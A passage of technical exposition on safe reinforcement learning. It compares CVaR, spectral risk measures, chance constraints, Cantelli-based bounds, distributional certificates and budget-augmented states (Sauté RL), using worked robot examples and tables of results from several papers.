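CVaR ignores the cheaper episodes completely and gives all the others equal weight. Under a limit on the worst tenth, an episode at the 89th percentile counts for nothing and one at the 91st counts as much as the worst of all. A spectral risk measure, which Carlo Acerbi introduced in 2002, lets the weight vary:

$$\rho_\sigma(C)=\int_0^1\sigma(u)\,F_C^{-1}(u)\,du .$$

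The weight function $\sigma$ must be non-negative, never decrease as $u$ rises, and integrate to 1. Worse episodes therefore never count for less than milder ones, which makes every spectral measure coherent. A constant weight of 1 gives the mean. A weight of $1/\alpha$ on the worst fraction $\alpha$ and zero elsewhere gives CVaR. VaR doesn't qualify, because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on the worse ones above it.

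The weight $\sigma(u)=2u$ gives the expected cost of the worse of two independent episodes. On the ledge, that is 100 times the chance that at least one of two crossings ends in a slip, or 18.1. The ledge would meet a limit of 25 on this measure but exceed the same limit on the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes.

*Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, by Dohyeong Kim, Taehyun Cho and colleagues (2024), trains policies under such limits. The method approximates the weight function by a staircase. A staircase is a weighted sum of CVaRs, so each step gets its own threshold:

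$$\rho_\sigma(C)=\min_{\nu_1,\dots,\nu_M}\ \sum_{i=1}^M w_i\Big(\nu_i+\frac{1}{\alpha_i}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu_i)^+\big]\Big),$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1 and $\alpha_i=1$ stands for the mean.

Training has two levels. The inner level holds the thresholds fixed, which turns the risk into the average of a known function of the episode cost, and finds the best policy. The policy needs the cost accumulated so far as an input. The outer level searches over the thresholds, using a learned probability distribution that shifts towards thresholds that lead to better policies.

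This separation makes a stronger convergence result possible. Chow and colleagues update the threshold and policy together and can guarantee only a local optimum. With fixed thresholds, the inner problem has the linear structure of a CMDP once the state includes past cost. Kim, Cho and colleagues prove convergence to a global optimum when the policy is a table, and describe this as the first such guarantee for risk-constrained reinforcement learning. Their neural-network version has no such guarantee, and a staircase with more steps requires searching over more thresholds.

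### Learning from a fraction of the episodes

Critics of CVaR object that it wastes most of the data. In the policy gradient above, an episode whose cost is below the threshold has no effect on the cost term. With $\alpha=5\%$, only 50 episodes in a batch of 1,000 contribute to that term.

The number of extra episodes needed to estimate the CVaR depends on the shape of the cost distribution. If costs follow a bell curve, estimating the average of the worst tenth as precisely as the mean takes about 3.7 times as many episodes, and estimating the average of the worst hundredth takes about 21 times as many. In the ledge example, the same number of episodes gives the mean and the CVaR equal relative precision. A policy that slips in 2.5% of episodes produces two or three slips per hundred, and those few slips determine both values. Limiting the mean instead of the CVaR therefore doesn't make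 rare accidents easier to learn about.

The objection is weaker against a limit on cost than against training that maximises the average reward of the worst episodes. The reward term in the Lagrangian uses every episode, so the agent still learns from its successes. A distributional critic also helps, provided it can represent rare failures such as a slip near the end of the ledge. After one such slip, it can raise the predicted tail of the cost for earlier positions, including those that the agent passed safely in other episodes.

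Chow and colleagues suggest importance sampling as future work. The simulator would produce dangerous episodes more often than they naturally occur, and the algorithm would give them less weight to compensate. This works when the designer knows how to make accidents more likely, for example by making the ledge slippery, but it is less useful for accidents nobody has thought of.

### The cost of caution

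Others object that tail limits make agents too cautious, and the evidence above partly supports them. On the task with one hazard, the average reward fell from 0.27 under the limit on mean cost to −0.43 under the limit on the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. On CarButton, the only method that satisfied the tail limit earned almost no reward.

Keswani and colleagues report a better trade-off. When they varied $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.2, smaller values reduced the average cost while the reward stayed competitive. WCSAC with a limit on the worst 90% had a lower cost and a higher reward than SAC-Lagrangian. So a tail limit doesn't always reduce reward in practice, perhaps because a policy trained with a mean limit is often far from the best one that limit allows.

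The limit itself accounts for some of the lost reward. On the ledge without the gravel path, no policy can earn more than 7.05 if the worst tenth of its episodes must average a cost of 25 or less. An agent is overcautious only if it leaves part of the budget unused and a riskier policy would have earned more. WCSAC with a limit on the worst half of episodes may be an example, since that half averaged 3.6 against a budget of 15. A poor estimate of the tail or a badly converted budget could cause this, and fixing it wouldn't require giving up the limit.

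The experiments also make tail limits appear to sacrifice more reward than they need to, because they apply the same budget to the tail as to the mean. A budget of 25 for the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes is much stricter than a budget of 25 for the mean over all episodes. A designer who was content with a mean of 25 and wanted protection only against extreme episodes could set the tail budget at 60 or 100. The designer would have to decide how bad the worst tenth of episodes may be, which a mean budget does not require.

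## The case for limiting the probability of exceeding the budget

A designer who limits the cost of the worst tenth of episodes has to decide how bad those episodes may be. A chance constraint, $\mathbb{P}(C>d)\le\varepsilon$, requires only a limit on how often an episode may exceed the budget, and engineers often have that figure already. For example, a communications network has a target for the share of packets it may lose, and a carmaker needs a cap on the probability of an accident. Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call such a figure an outage probability. They would use CVaR for an insurer setting premiums, but limit the outage probability for a self-driving car.

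A CVaR limit also bounds the probability of exceeding the budget, but in the ledge example, with a budget of 25 and $\varepsilon=10\%$, it lowers the best reward from 10 to 7.05. A designer who only needs to keep that probability within 10% has no reason to accept the lower reward.

### Breaking a budget or leaving a safe set

Researchers use chance constraints for two different events. One is that the episode cost exceeds the budget. The other is that the agent leaves a set of safe states at least once, and the limit is then

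$$\mathbb{P}(s_t\in\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}\ \text{for every } t)\ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

Leaving the safe set is a special case of exceeding the budget, with a cost of 1 for every unsafe step and a budget of zero. With a larger budget, a robot can leave the safe set without exceeding the budget, for example by spending three steps inside a hazard when the budget allows 25. On the gravel path, wheel wear can exceed the budget without the robot entering an unsafe place. A safe set therefore suits collisions better than wear or energy use. On the ledge, the two events coincide because a single slip exceeds the budget.

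### Charging for the breach itself

The most direct method charges 1 at the end of an episode that broke the budget and 0 otherwise. The expected charge is the probability of a breach, so the task becomes an ordinary CMDP with a budget of $\varepsilon$. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, credit this indicator cost to Geibel and Wysotzki's work of 2005, among others. The policy gradient is the one used for CVaR with a simpler penalty:

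$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\big(R-\lambda\,\mathbf{1}\{C>d\}\big)\Big].$$

The drawback is a sparse signal. If a policy breaks its budget in 2% of episodes, the other 98% carry no penalty at all.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derive the matching gradient for a safe set. Let $G$ be 1 if the whole episode stays safe and 0 otherwise. Then

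$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{P}(\text{safe})=\mathbb{E}\Big[G\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

In the usual reward gradient, an action gets credit only for rewards that come after it. In the gradient of the probability of staying safe, the outcome of the whole episode multiplies the term for every action, because one unsafe step at the start makes the episode unsafe whatever the agent does later. Chen and colleagues present this as the first explicit formula for the gradient, though Chow and colleagues had already trained policies by gradient under a chance constraint on total cost. An estimate from one episode is zero if that episode was unsafe, so the agent learns about safety only from safe episodes.

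In *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) extend their earlier method with a critic that predicts the chance of staying safe from the next step on. This prediction replaces the later part of $G$, so an episode that fails at step 60 still provides information about the first 59 steps. At the fork before the ledge, a perfect critic would give every decision to cross a weight of 0.905. Without a critic, the weight is 1 after a clean crossing and 0 after a slip. The team proves that the critic reduces the variance of the weights, but the proof leaves out the $\nabla\log\pi$ terms, so lower variance in the gradient itself remains an intuition.

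After each episode, the multiplier falls by $\eta\varepsilon$ if the episode was safe and rises by $\eta(1-\varepsilon)$ if it was not, so with $\varepsilon=5\%$ one unsafe episode raises it as much as 19 safe ones lower it. The convergence results assume that the policy is trained almost fully between multiplier updates. They show that safety reaches its target on average over the policies produced but, as with a mean limit, do not guarantee that the final policy meets it.

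### What the average limit gives up

Many earlier methods avoided this gradient by limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to $\varepsilon$, the cautious substitute for a chance constraint. Chen and colleagues bound how much reward it can cost. Let $J_{\text{avg}}$ be the best reward under the substitute and $J_{\text{prob}}$ the best under the chance constraint, for episodes with steps 0 to $T$. If the policy class can represent every policy,

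$$J_{\text{avg}}\ \le\ J_{\text{prob}}\ \le\ J_{\text{avg}}+\lambda^\star\,\varepsilon\,\frac{T}{T+1},$$

where $\lambda^\star$ is the best multiplier for a limit on the expected share of unsafe steps.

The left side holds because the substitute is stricter than the chance constraint. For the right side, an episode's unsafe share is at most 1, so a policy that meets the chance constraint has an expected unsafe share of at most $\varepsilon$. The substitute allows only $\varepsilon/(T+1)$. Relaxing the average limit from $\varepsilon/(T+1)$ to $\varepsilon$ adds at most $\lambda^\star$ times the difference to the reward, because $\lambda^\star$ is the slope of a concave reward curve.

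Suppose a fallen robot lies in the unsafe area for ten steps before the episode ends. An agent that always takes the ledge then averages 0.95 unsafe steps. If this average is limited to 0.1, the agent can take the ledge in only 10.5% of episodes and earns a reward of 6.4. A chance constraint of 10% still lets it take the ledge every time, for a reward of 10. The theorem's upper bound for this case, with $T=110$, is about 53, which is consistent with the gap of 3.6 but too loose to predict it.

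In a simulated lunar landing, Chen and colleagues required the craft to stay below a set speed for the whole flight with 95% probability. Without a limit, 84.3% of flights complied, compared with 89.0% with an average limit, 93.3% with the basic safe-set gradient and 95.3% with the critic, which achieved a return close to that of the unconstrained policy. The theorem doesn't explain the 89.0%, because any policy that met the strict substitute would be at least 95% safe. Either the trained policy didn't meet the average limit, or that limit was looser than the strict substitute.

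On CarGoal, a driving task from Safety Gym, the method with the critic reached 99.1% safety and a return of 14.6, compared with 89.4% and 7.9 for the average limit. A single failed run could account for the whole difference in safety, because the 89.4% figure has a standard deviation of 29.8, which is what nine results near 99% and one at zero would give.

### Limiting the quantile

The same constraint can be written as $\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C)\le d$. In this form the violation is an amount of cost, so with a budget of 15 the multiplier responds differently to a VaR of 16 and one of 60. Quantile constrained policy optimization (QCPO), from Jung and colleagues, maximises

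$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\big(\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(C)-d\big),$$

with both reward and cost discounted. The difficulty is the gradient. The usual policy gradient needs a quantity that adds up over steps, and a quantile doesn't.

QCPO therefore approximates the quantile by an expected sum, with an extra cost at each step. Let $q(s)$ be the quantile of future cost from state $s$. After a step with cost $c$, the total lands exactly on $q(s)$ if the remaining cost is $(q(s)-c)/\gamma$. Let $w$ be the probability density of that value at the next state, divided by its average over all possible next states. Then, approximately,

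$$q(s)\approx\mathbb{E}\big[w\,(c+\gamma\,q(s'))\big],\qquad \tilde c=(w-1)\,(c+\gamma\,q(s')),$$

where $\tilde c$ is the extra cost. It is positive for steps that are likelier than average to lead to an episode right at the quantile, and negative for the rest. Because $\tilde c$ depends on the policy, QCPO computes it for the old policy and holds it fixed during each small PPO update.

The derivation of $\tilde c$ assumes a smooth cost distribution and a deterministic environment, so that all variation in cost comes from the policy. The ledge violates both assumptions. Its VaR jumps from 0 to 100 as the ledge gets longer, so it provides no useful gradient.

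The weight $w$ also requires a density far out in the tail, where data are scarce. For this Jung and colleagues turn to large deviations theory, which describes how fast the probability of an extreme total shrinks. For the average of $n$ independent quantities, the chance of exceeding a high level $x$ behaves like $e^{-nI(x)}$, where $I$ is the rate function. A bell curve fixes $I$ as quadratic. QCPO instead learns two numbers for each state, $k$ and $\beta$, and models the tail as

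$$\mathbb{P}(C>x)=e^{-(x/\beta)^k},$$

which is a Weibull distribution. It fits the curve to the highest few outputs of a quantile critic. Suppose the critic puts the 80% quantile at 10 and the 90% quantile at 15. The Weibull curve through these points gives a 1.4% chance of a cost above 30, while the bell curve through the same points gives 0.5%.

In three simulated serving-robot tasks, the budget was 15 steps of contact with the wrong objects. PPO with a multiplier on the mean kept average cost near 15, but about 35% of episodes exceeded the budget. The Gaussian version of WCSAC, whose CVaR limit should have been stricter than necessary, met the target for how often episodes could exceed the budget only in the easiest task. QCPO stayed near its targets of 10% and 20% in all three tasks, and in the easiest it earned more reward than WCSAC. These targets are loose by engineering standards,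 and the tests do not show that the fitted tail would be accurate at 1% or 0.1%.

### Counting failures in a model

An algorithm with a model of the dynamics can simulate thousands of episodes and count the failures. *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System* (Peng, Mu and colleagues, 2020) does this for a car following another. The reward is higher for driving fast and close to the car ahead, but the gap must stay above 2 metres for 80 steps while random disturbances shift it.

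Their chance-constrained actor-critic (CCAC) simulates 8,192 trajectories per update and takes the safe share, $\hat p$, as its estimate of the safe probability. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\tfrac12\,b\,\big(\max\{1-\varepsilon-\hat p,\ 0\}\big)^2 ,$$

where the weight $b$ grows during training. The gradient of $\hat p$ is hard to obtain from the model, so CCAC substitutes the direction that lowers the expected number of unsafe steps. It finds that direction by differentiating through the dynamics, with a smooth curve in place of the jump from safe to unsafe. The expected number of steps thus supplies only a direction. The measured probability decides whether to push at all, and the push stops once $\hat p$ reaches the target.

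The comparison includes a model-free multiplier method that limits the expected number of unsafe steps, a fixed penalty with two weights, and two standard control techniques. These are stochastic predictive control, which plans ahead at every step, and shielding, which corrects the actions of an unconstrained policy.

| Method | Safe at target 90% | Reward | Safe at target 99.9% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
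| CCAC | 90.28% | 50.2 | 99.88% | 44.0 |
| Limit on expected unsafe steps | 99.72% | 31.8 | 99.43% | 29.9 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 10 | 0.18% | 196.1 | 0.18% | 196.1 |
| Fixed penalty, weight 20 | 100.00% | 43.1 | 100.00% | 43.1 |
| Stochastic predictive control | 99.41% | 43.5 | 99.95% | 42.2 |
| Shielding | 91.84% | 42.7 | 91.89% | 42.7 |

CCAC comes closest to the 90% target and uses the permitted risk to earn reward. A designer would want a constraint rather than a fixed penalty because doubling the penalty's weight takes the car from almost never safe to always safe. Peng and colleagues attribute the second method's low reward to its conservative bound, but the bound can be only part of the reason, because predictive control was about as safe and earned a reward of 43.5.

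At the stricter target, CCAC ends just below 99.9%. Training with a penalty that applies only outside the limit tends to stop slightly outside it, and a policy at exactly 99.9% would have only about eight unsafe trajectories in 8,192. The larger weakness is that the algorithm needs a differentiable model of the dynamics and the right noise distribution. If either is wrong, its count of failures will be wrong.

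### A bound from the mean and variance

Instead of estimating the probability of a breach, an algorithm can limit something that is never smaller. Cantelli's inequality provides such a bound from the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the episode cost. For a distance $k>0$ above the mean and any $u\ge 0$,

$$\mathbb{P}(C-\mu\ge k)\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[(C-\mu+u)^2]}{(k+u)^2}=\frac{\sigma^2+u^2}{(k+u)^2},$$

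because $(C-\mu+u)^2$ is at least $(k+u)^2$ whenever $C-\mu\ge k$. The right side is smallest at $u=\sigma^2/k$, where it equals $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+k^2)$. Setting $k=d-\mu$ and requiring the result to be at most $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\Big(\frac1\varepsilon-1\Big)\sigma^2\le(d-\mu)^2,\qquad \mu\le d .$$

The second condition matters because squaring loses the sign. A policy whose cost is always 200 has no variance, so it would pass the first condition even with a budget of 25.

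For $\varepsilon=10\%$, the budget must be at least three standard deviations above the mean. On the ledge, $\mu=9.5$ and $\sigma\approx29.4$, so the budget must be at least about 98. For a budget of 25, the inequality gives an upper bound of 78% on the probability of a breach, but the true probability is 9.5%. To satisfy the condition with that budget, an agent can take the ledge in only 7% of episodes, for a reward of 6.3.

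Tangri and Calliess note that when costs may take any value, no bound from these two numbers alone can be tighter than Cantelli's. When costs are never negative, the simpler bound $\mu/d$ allows the ledge in 26% of episodes, compared with 7% under Cantelli's condition. Cantelli's condition does better on the gravel path, where the cost never varies, and allows every trip.

Tangri and Calliess build the condition into an algorithm called Canary. Variance isn't a sum over steps, but the squared total is. If $y_t$ is the cost accumulated before step $t$, then without discounting

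$$C^2=\sum_t\big(c_t^2+2\,y_t\,c_t\big).$$

A critic can therefore learn $\mathbb{E}[C^2]$ from the amount each step adds to the squared total cost, if the state includes $y_t$. This amount grows with past cost. For example, a robot's first collision adds 1, and its eleventh adds 21.

Canary then updates the policy inside a trust region, as CPO does, with both conditions as constraints. If no policy in the region has an estimated mean within budget, the update lowers the mean as far as possible. If the mean can be brought within budget but the first condition cannot be met, the update reduces the violation of that condition. If both conditions can be met, it maximises reward. Tangri and Calliess prove a CPO-style bound on the violation after an exact reward-maximising update, but the bound grows without limit as the cost discount approaches 1. Their experiments use undiscounted costs, so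 the bound provides no guarantee for them.

The tests allow the policy to exceed the budget in 2% of episodes. EcoAnt has a walking robot with a limited battery, PointGoal has a robot among hazards, and IcyLake is a small grid with icy squares. CPO uses the indicator cost, while CPPO (a PPO method with a multiplier) and CVaR-CPO limit the CVaR. Each method had 30 training runs, and the figures cover the second half of training.

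| Task | Method | Episodes over budget | Runs within 2% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| EcoAnt | CPO | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CPPO | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| EcoAnt | CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CPPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| PointGoal | CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
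| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CPO | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CPPO | 35.4% | 0% | 1.00 |
| IcyLake | CVaR-CPO | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

Canary has the lowest breach rate in every task, and only CVaR-CPO on PointGoal matches its share of compliant runs. The trade-off is lower reward. On EcoAnt, Canary breaks the budget a tenth as often as the limit allows and earns a reward of 81, compared with 203 for the indicator method, which has a breach rate of 3.0%. A fairer test would tighten the other methods' targets until all the methods, including Canary, broke the budget equally often. Tangri and Calliess attribute Canary's reliability partly to more stable estimates at small $\varepsilon$ and partly to its conservative bound.

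With $\varepsilon=2\%$, Cantelli's condition requires a budget seven standard deviations above the mean cost. The typical distance was 6.1 on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal, and no run in either task satisfied the condition. Even without the guarantee, the true breach rates stayed below 2% because the inequality is conservative. Assuming a normal distribution would have badly underestimated the risk, since it predicts breach rates of around one in a billion and one in ten million at those distances, while the real rates were 0.2% and 1.1%.

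In a separate sweep of thresholds on IcyLake, breach rates settled at between a quarter and a half of the threshold $\varepsilon$. A designer could therefore choose a larger $\varepsilon$ to recover some reward, but the bound would no longer guarantee the original target, so the designer would be relying on measured breach rates.

### Certifying every policy at once

Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, compute a bound on the breach probability by recursion, much as the critic for the ledge worked backwards to 9.5%. The extra ingredient is the budget left. Let $q(s,b,h)$ be the probability of breaking the budget from state $s$ at step $h$ with $b$ remaining. If the policy takes action $a$ there,

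$$q(s,b,h)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;q\big(s',\,b-\gamma^h c(s,a),\,h+1\big).$$

At the final step, $q$ is 1 if $b$ is negative and 0 otherwise. Suppose a slip on the ledge cost only 20 and the robot carried on. A budget of 25 would cover one slip but not two, so $q$ would start at 0.46%. A slip halfway across would leave a budget of 5 and raise $q$ to 4.9%.

To keep the table finite, Lu and Yi round the starting budget down and each cost up, and set aside enough budget for all discounted costs after a chosen horizon. These choices can only raise the computed probability of exceeding the budget, so the method may reject a safe policy whose total cost often falls just below it.

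The transition probabilities are unknown, so the algorithm draws $n$ samples of the next state for every state and action. At each step of the recursion, it uses the distribution with the highest breach probability among all those close enough to the samples in Kullback–Leibler divergence, including some that give positive probability to unobserved outcomes. This produces a pessimistic certificate that covers epistemic uncertainty as well as chance. With high probability, the certificate is at least the true breach probability for every policy in the table's class simultaneously.

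That breadth requires many samples. On the ledge, with about 100 state-action pairs and 95% confidence, the certificate must still allow for a 41% chance of slipping on every step after 20 clean samples of each step. Certifying that a full crossing has less than a 10% chance of breaking the budget takes about 16,500 clean samples per step. By contrast, 29 clean crossings in a row would show, at the same confidence, that one route breaks the budget less than 10% of the time, provided the route was fixed in advance. Trying many policies on 29 episodes each and keeping one that came out clean would be much weaker evidence, whereas the certificate stays valid for a policy chosen after seeing the data.

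Lu and Yi prove that the total number of samples needed grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

$$|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|\left(\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^3g^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\rho^2}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $g$ is the permitted shortfall in reward. The shortfall is measured against the best policy whose rounded breach probability is at least $\rho$ below the limit. They also prove a matching lower bound. The reward term is the same as for an ordinary Markov decision process, so in this respect a chance constraint is no harder to learn. The numbers are still large. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=1\%$, the second term alone comes to a million samples per state-action pair before constants.

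The upper bound also assumes a planner that can find a near-optimal policy among those the certificate accepts. Lu and Yi treat this planner as an oracle, so the theorem doesn't count its computing time. Exact planning of this kind is NP-hard for deterministic policies. The theorem also requires a simulator that can start anywhere and a known cap on how many states can follow each action. The result shows that a shortage of data need not be the main obstacle, but planning can still be computationally hard.

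A simulation of a battery on a 14-node power grid was small enough for the algorithm to enumerate its candidate policies. The chance constraint allowed overloads to exceed their budget with 15% probability. With 5,000 samples per state-action pair, the algorithm found the best policy in all 60 trials, with a return of 4.464. Limiting the probability directly gave a return only 0.2% higher than a limit on expected cost strict enough to guarantee the same 15% limit, which returned 4.455 even with known transitions.

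For larger problems, Lu and Yi offer a policy-gradient version that uses breach indicators and then tests the final policy on fresh episodes. It returns "unresolved" if the measured breach rate plus a margin exceeds the limit. This version avoids the planning oracle, but its policy may be far from the best. Confirming a policy takes many test episodes when its breach rate is close to the limit. The ledge's breach rate of 9.5% is less than half a point below the 10% limit, so by their formula it would take about 320,000 test crossings to accept it reliably at 95% confidence.

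### When the size of the breach matters

When the budget is 25, a chance constraint treats costs of 26 and 2,600 as the same failure. In the buyer experiment by Chow and colleagues, one policy met its chance constraint and still had a worse tail than a policy with no limit. The indicator cost can even encourage a worse tail. It stops increasing once an episode exceeds the budget, so an agent that gains reward from further collisions has no reason to avoid them.

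This doesn't matter when every breach is equally bad, as when any crash destroys the robot and ends the episode. Where severity varies, a designer can use several chance constraints to limit the tail of the cost distribution. Lu and Yi's method accepts any number of them, each with its own cost, budget and probability. Adding a 1% limit on costs above 50 would cut use of the ledge to 10.5% of episodes. A designer could also limit the mean. A mean budget of 5 alongside the 10% limit would allow the robot to use the ledge in about 53% of episodes, and in fewer if slips had a higher cost.

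Cantelli's condition accounts for the severity of breaches without a second limit, because larger breaches raise the variance of the cost. If a policy meets the condition at 2%, its cost can exceed its mean by more than twice the distance between the mean and the budget in at most about 0.5% of episodes. Limiting the plain indicator to 2% gives no such bound, because the breaches it permits could all be of any size.

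## The case for tracking the remaining budget during the episode

Lu and Yi's certificates use the remaining budget to compute the chance of a breach. An agent can also use the remaining budget to decide how to act. Suppose a robot's trip has two stages. The first costs 0 or 20 with equal probability. In the second, the robot takes either a fast route, with a cost of 10 and a reward of 10, or a slow route, with no cost and a reward of 6. The total cost of a trip may not exceed 25.

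If the first stage incurs no cost, the robot can go fast and finish with a total cost of 10. If the first stage incurs a cost of 20, going fast would bring the total to 30, so the robot has to go slow. A robot that tracks its cumulative cost can therefore go fast half the time, for an average reward of 8, while one that observes only its current position can't distinguish the two cases, so it must always go slow and receives a reward of 6.

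Under a limit on average cost, the robot gains nothing by tracking the cost it has already incurred. With a mean budget of 15, it could go fast on any half of its trips and still meet the limit.

### The budget left as part of the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, give the agent this memory by adding the budget left, $b$, to the state. ("Sauté" is short for "safety augmented".) It starts at $d$ and changes after every step:

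$$b_{t+1}=\frac{b_t-c_t}{\gamma},\qquad b_0=d .$$

Without discounting, the remaining budget $b$ falls by the cost of each step. With discounting, what remains after each step is also divided by $\gamma$, which restates the budget in terms of current costs. At $\gamma=0.99$, a budget of 25 grows to 68 after 100 steps if no costs are incurred.

The reward changes once the budget has run out:

$$\tilde r_t=\begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } b_t\ge 0,\\ -n & \text{if } b_t<0,\end{cases}$$

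where $n$ is a large penalty. Costs are never negative, so a spent budget never recovers and the penalty repeats at every later step.

With the remaining budget included in the state, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process with no separate constraint, so the usual Bellman equation holds and there is no Lagrange multiplier to learn. Sootla and colleagues implement this change as a wrapper around the environment, which lets them use PPO, SAC and other standard algorithms almost unchanged.

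With an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget, the best policy is guaranteed to keep every episode within the budget (with probability 1), provided its value is finite. It also earns the most reward of any policy that does so. Sootla and colleagues also prove that, as a finite penalty grows, the best value converges to the best value under the infinite penalty. They assume that rewards are bounded, the set of actions is closed and bounded, and a small change in state or action changes the distribution of the next state only slightly.

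A program has to train with a finite penalty $n$, so the agent can again trade a risk of exceeding the budget for more reward. On the ledge, a slip exceeds the budget and ends the episode, so the agent incurs the penalty only once. The ledge is worth $10-0.095\,n$ and the detour 6, so the agent takes the ledge whenever $n$ is below 42 and slips in 9.5% of episodes. With $n=200$, it would give up the extra 4 points of reward only if the chance of a slip were above 2%. A larger penalty rules out rarer breaches but can disrupt training. In a simulated double pendulum, where rewards per step were at most about 1, penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 produced more extreme episodes than a penalty of 100.

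### Results on Car Goal

Sootla and colleagues tested the method with TRPO on several tasks. In Car Goal, a car-like robot drives to a goal near a hazard, and each step inside the hazard has a cost of 1. They set the budget to about 20, the average cost of a policy trained with no limit. The figures below come from training.

| Method | Reward | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
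| No limit | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Lagrangian, mean cost | 2.91 | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID Lagrangian, mean cost | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Lagrangian, worst 1% | 2.72 | 1.0 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Sauté loses about 5% of the reward and almost eliminates the cost. But its mean cost is 0.22 and at most 1% of its episodes incur any cost, so the episodes that do must average at least 22, which means some of them exceeded the budget.

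The comparison also favors Sauté in one respect, because the policy with no limit already has a mean cost equal to the budget, which left the three methods that limit the mean with almost nothing to correct. All three met their own limit, and their 90% quantiles show how much a limit on the mean allows. Sootla and colleagues also tuned Sauté's settings for this task but left CPO and the plain Lagrangian method at their defaults.

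The double-pendulum task gives clearer evidence that tracking the remaining budget helps. When Sootla and colleagues kept the penalty but removed the budget from the state, the agent left much of its budget unused and performed much worse. Removing the budget did little harm in a single-pendulum task, where every episode started from nearly the same position. Costs therefore built up in nearly the same way each time, and the agent had little need to track them.

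Because the budget is an input, one policy can serve several budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy with starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and it kept to budgets of 40 and 80 better than a policy trained only on 60. An agent can still exceed a budget it receives as input, as one did in a 2026 test.

### When no policy can keep the limit

It may be impossible to keep every episode within the limit, for example when even the detour has a one-in-a-million chance of a fall. Under an infinite penalty, every policy that reaches the goal then has a value of minus infinity, so the detour no longer scores higher than the ledge. Sootla and colleagues kept the hazards in fixed positions because random ones might have created "unsolvable problems".

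Unbounded noise causes the same difficulty. Sootla and colleagues point out that Gaussian noise meets their continuity condition. But Gaussian noise has no maximum value, so in principle a series of large disturbances could push a robot into a hazard and keep it there whatever the policy did.

With a finite penalty, the agent still ranks the options sensibly. With $n=200$, the ledge is worth about −9 and the slightly risky detour 5.9998, so the agent takes the detour. The designer is in effect choosing how heavily to penalize a breach and should measure the resulting breach rate.

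Like the indicator cost, the penalty does not depend on the size of a breach. After a breach, the agent may hurry to end the episode to stop the penalties. Tracking the budget can also lead the robot to take more risks when it has been lucky. In the two-stage example, all of the fast trips follow a first stage that incurred no cost. This is reasonable when the cost measures battery use. But when it counts collisions, a person who meets the robot late in a run without collisions may be at greater risk, because the robot has more of its budget left.

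### Why a tail limit needs the same memory

Suppose the most expensive half of the robot's two-stage trips may cost at most 25 on average. These are the trips whose first stage cost 20, since they always cost more in total than trips whose first stage was free. If the robot remembers the first stage's cost, it can go fast after every free first stage and after half of those that cost 20. The trips in the most expensive half then cost 20 or 30 with equal probability, which averages 25, and the robot goes fast on 75% of all trips. Without memory, it would have to go fast equally often in both cases, and could go fast on only 50% of trips.

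Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Beyond CVaR*, describe how Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott handled this in 2011. Bäuerle and Ott wanted the policy with the lowest CVaR. The threshold formula turns this into two searches:

$$\min_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_\nu\Big\{\nu+\frac1\alpha\,\min_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

The outer search tries different values of the threshold $\nu$. For each value, the inner search looks for the policy with the least average overshoot. The agent tracks how far it is below the threshold as $b$, using Sauté's update rule with $b_0=\nu$ instead of $b_0=d$. The overshoot is how far $b$ is below zero at the end of the episode, so the best action depends only on the state and $b$.

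When a cost limit accompanies a reward, the inner search maximises the reward while keeping the average overshoot at or below $\alpha(d-\nu)$. In the two-stage example with a threshold of 20, this limit on the average overshoot is 2.5. Going fast after a zero-cost first stage causes no overshoot. Going fast after a high-cost first stage overshoots by 10, so doing it on a quarter of all trips brings the average overshoot to exactly 2.5.

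The idea of adding a summary of the past to the state is much older. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces it to a paper from 1977. It also works for the chance constraint. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) turns a limit on a quantile into an ordinary decision process by giving the final state a value of 0 or 1, depending on the sign of the tracked number. Without discounting, the limits differ only in where $b$ starts and what the agent pays at the end:

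| Limit | Starting value of $b$ | Charge if $b$ ends below zero |
|---|---|---|
| Every episode | budget $d$ | infinite |
| Probability of a breach | budget $d$ | 1 |
| Average of the worst episodes | threshold $\nu$ | the overshoot, $-b$ |

### Plans that change halfway

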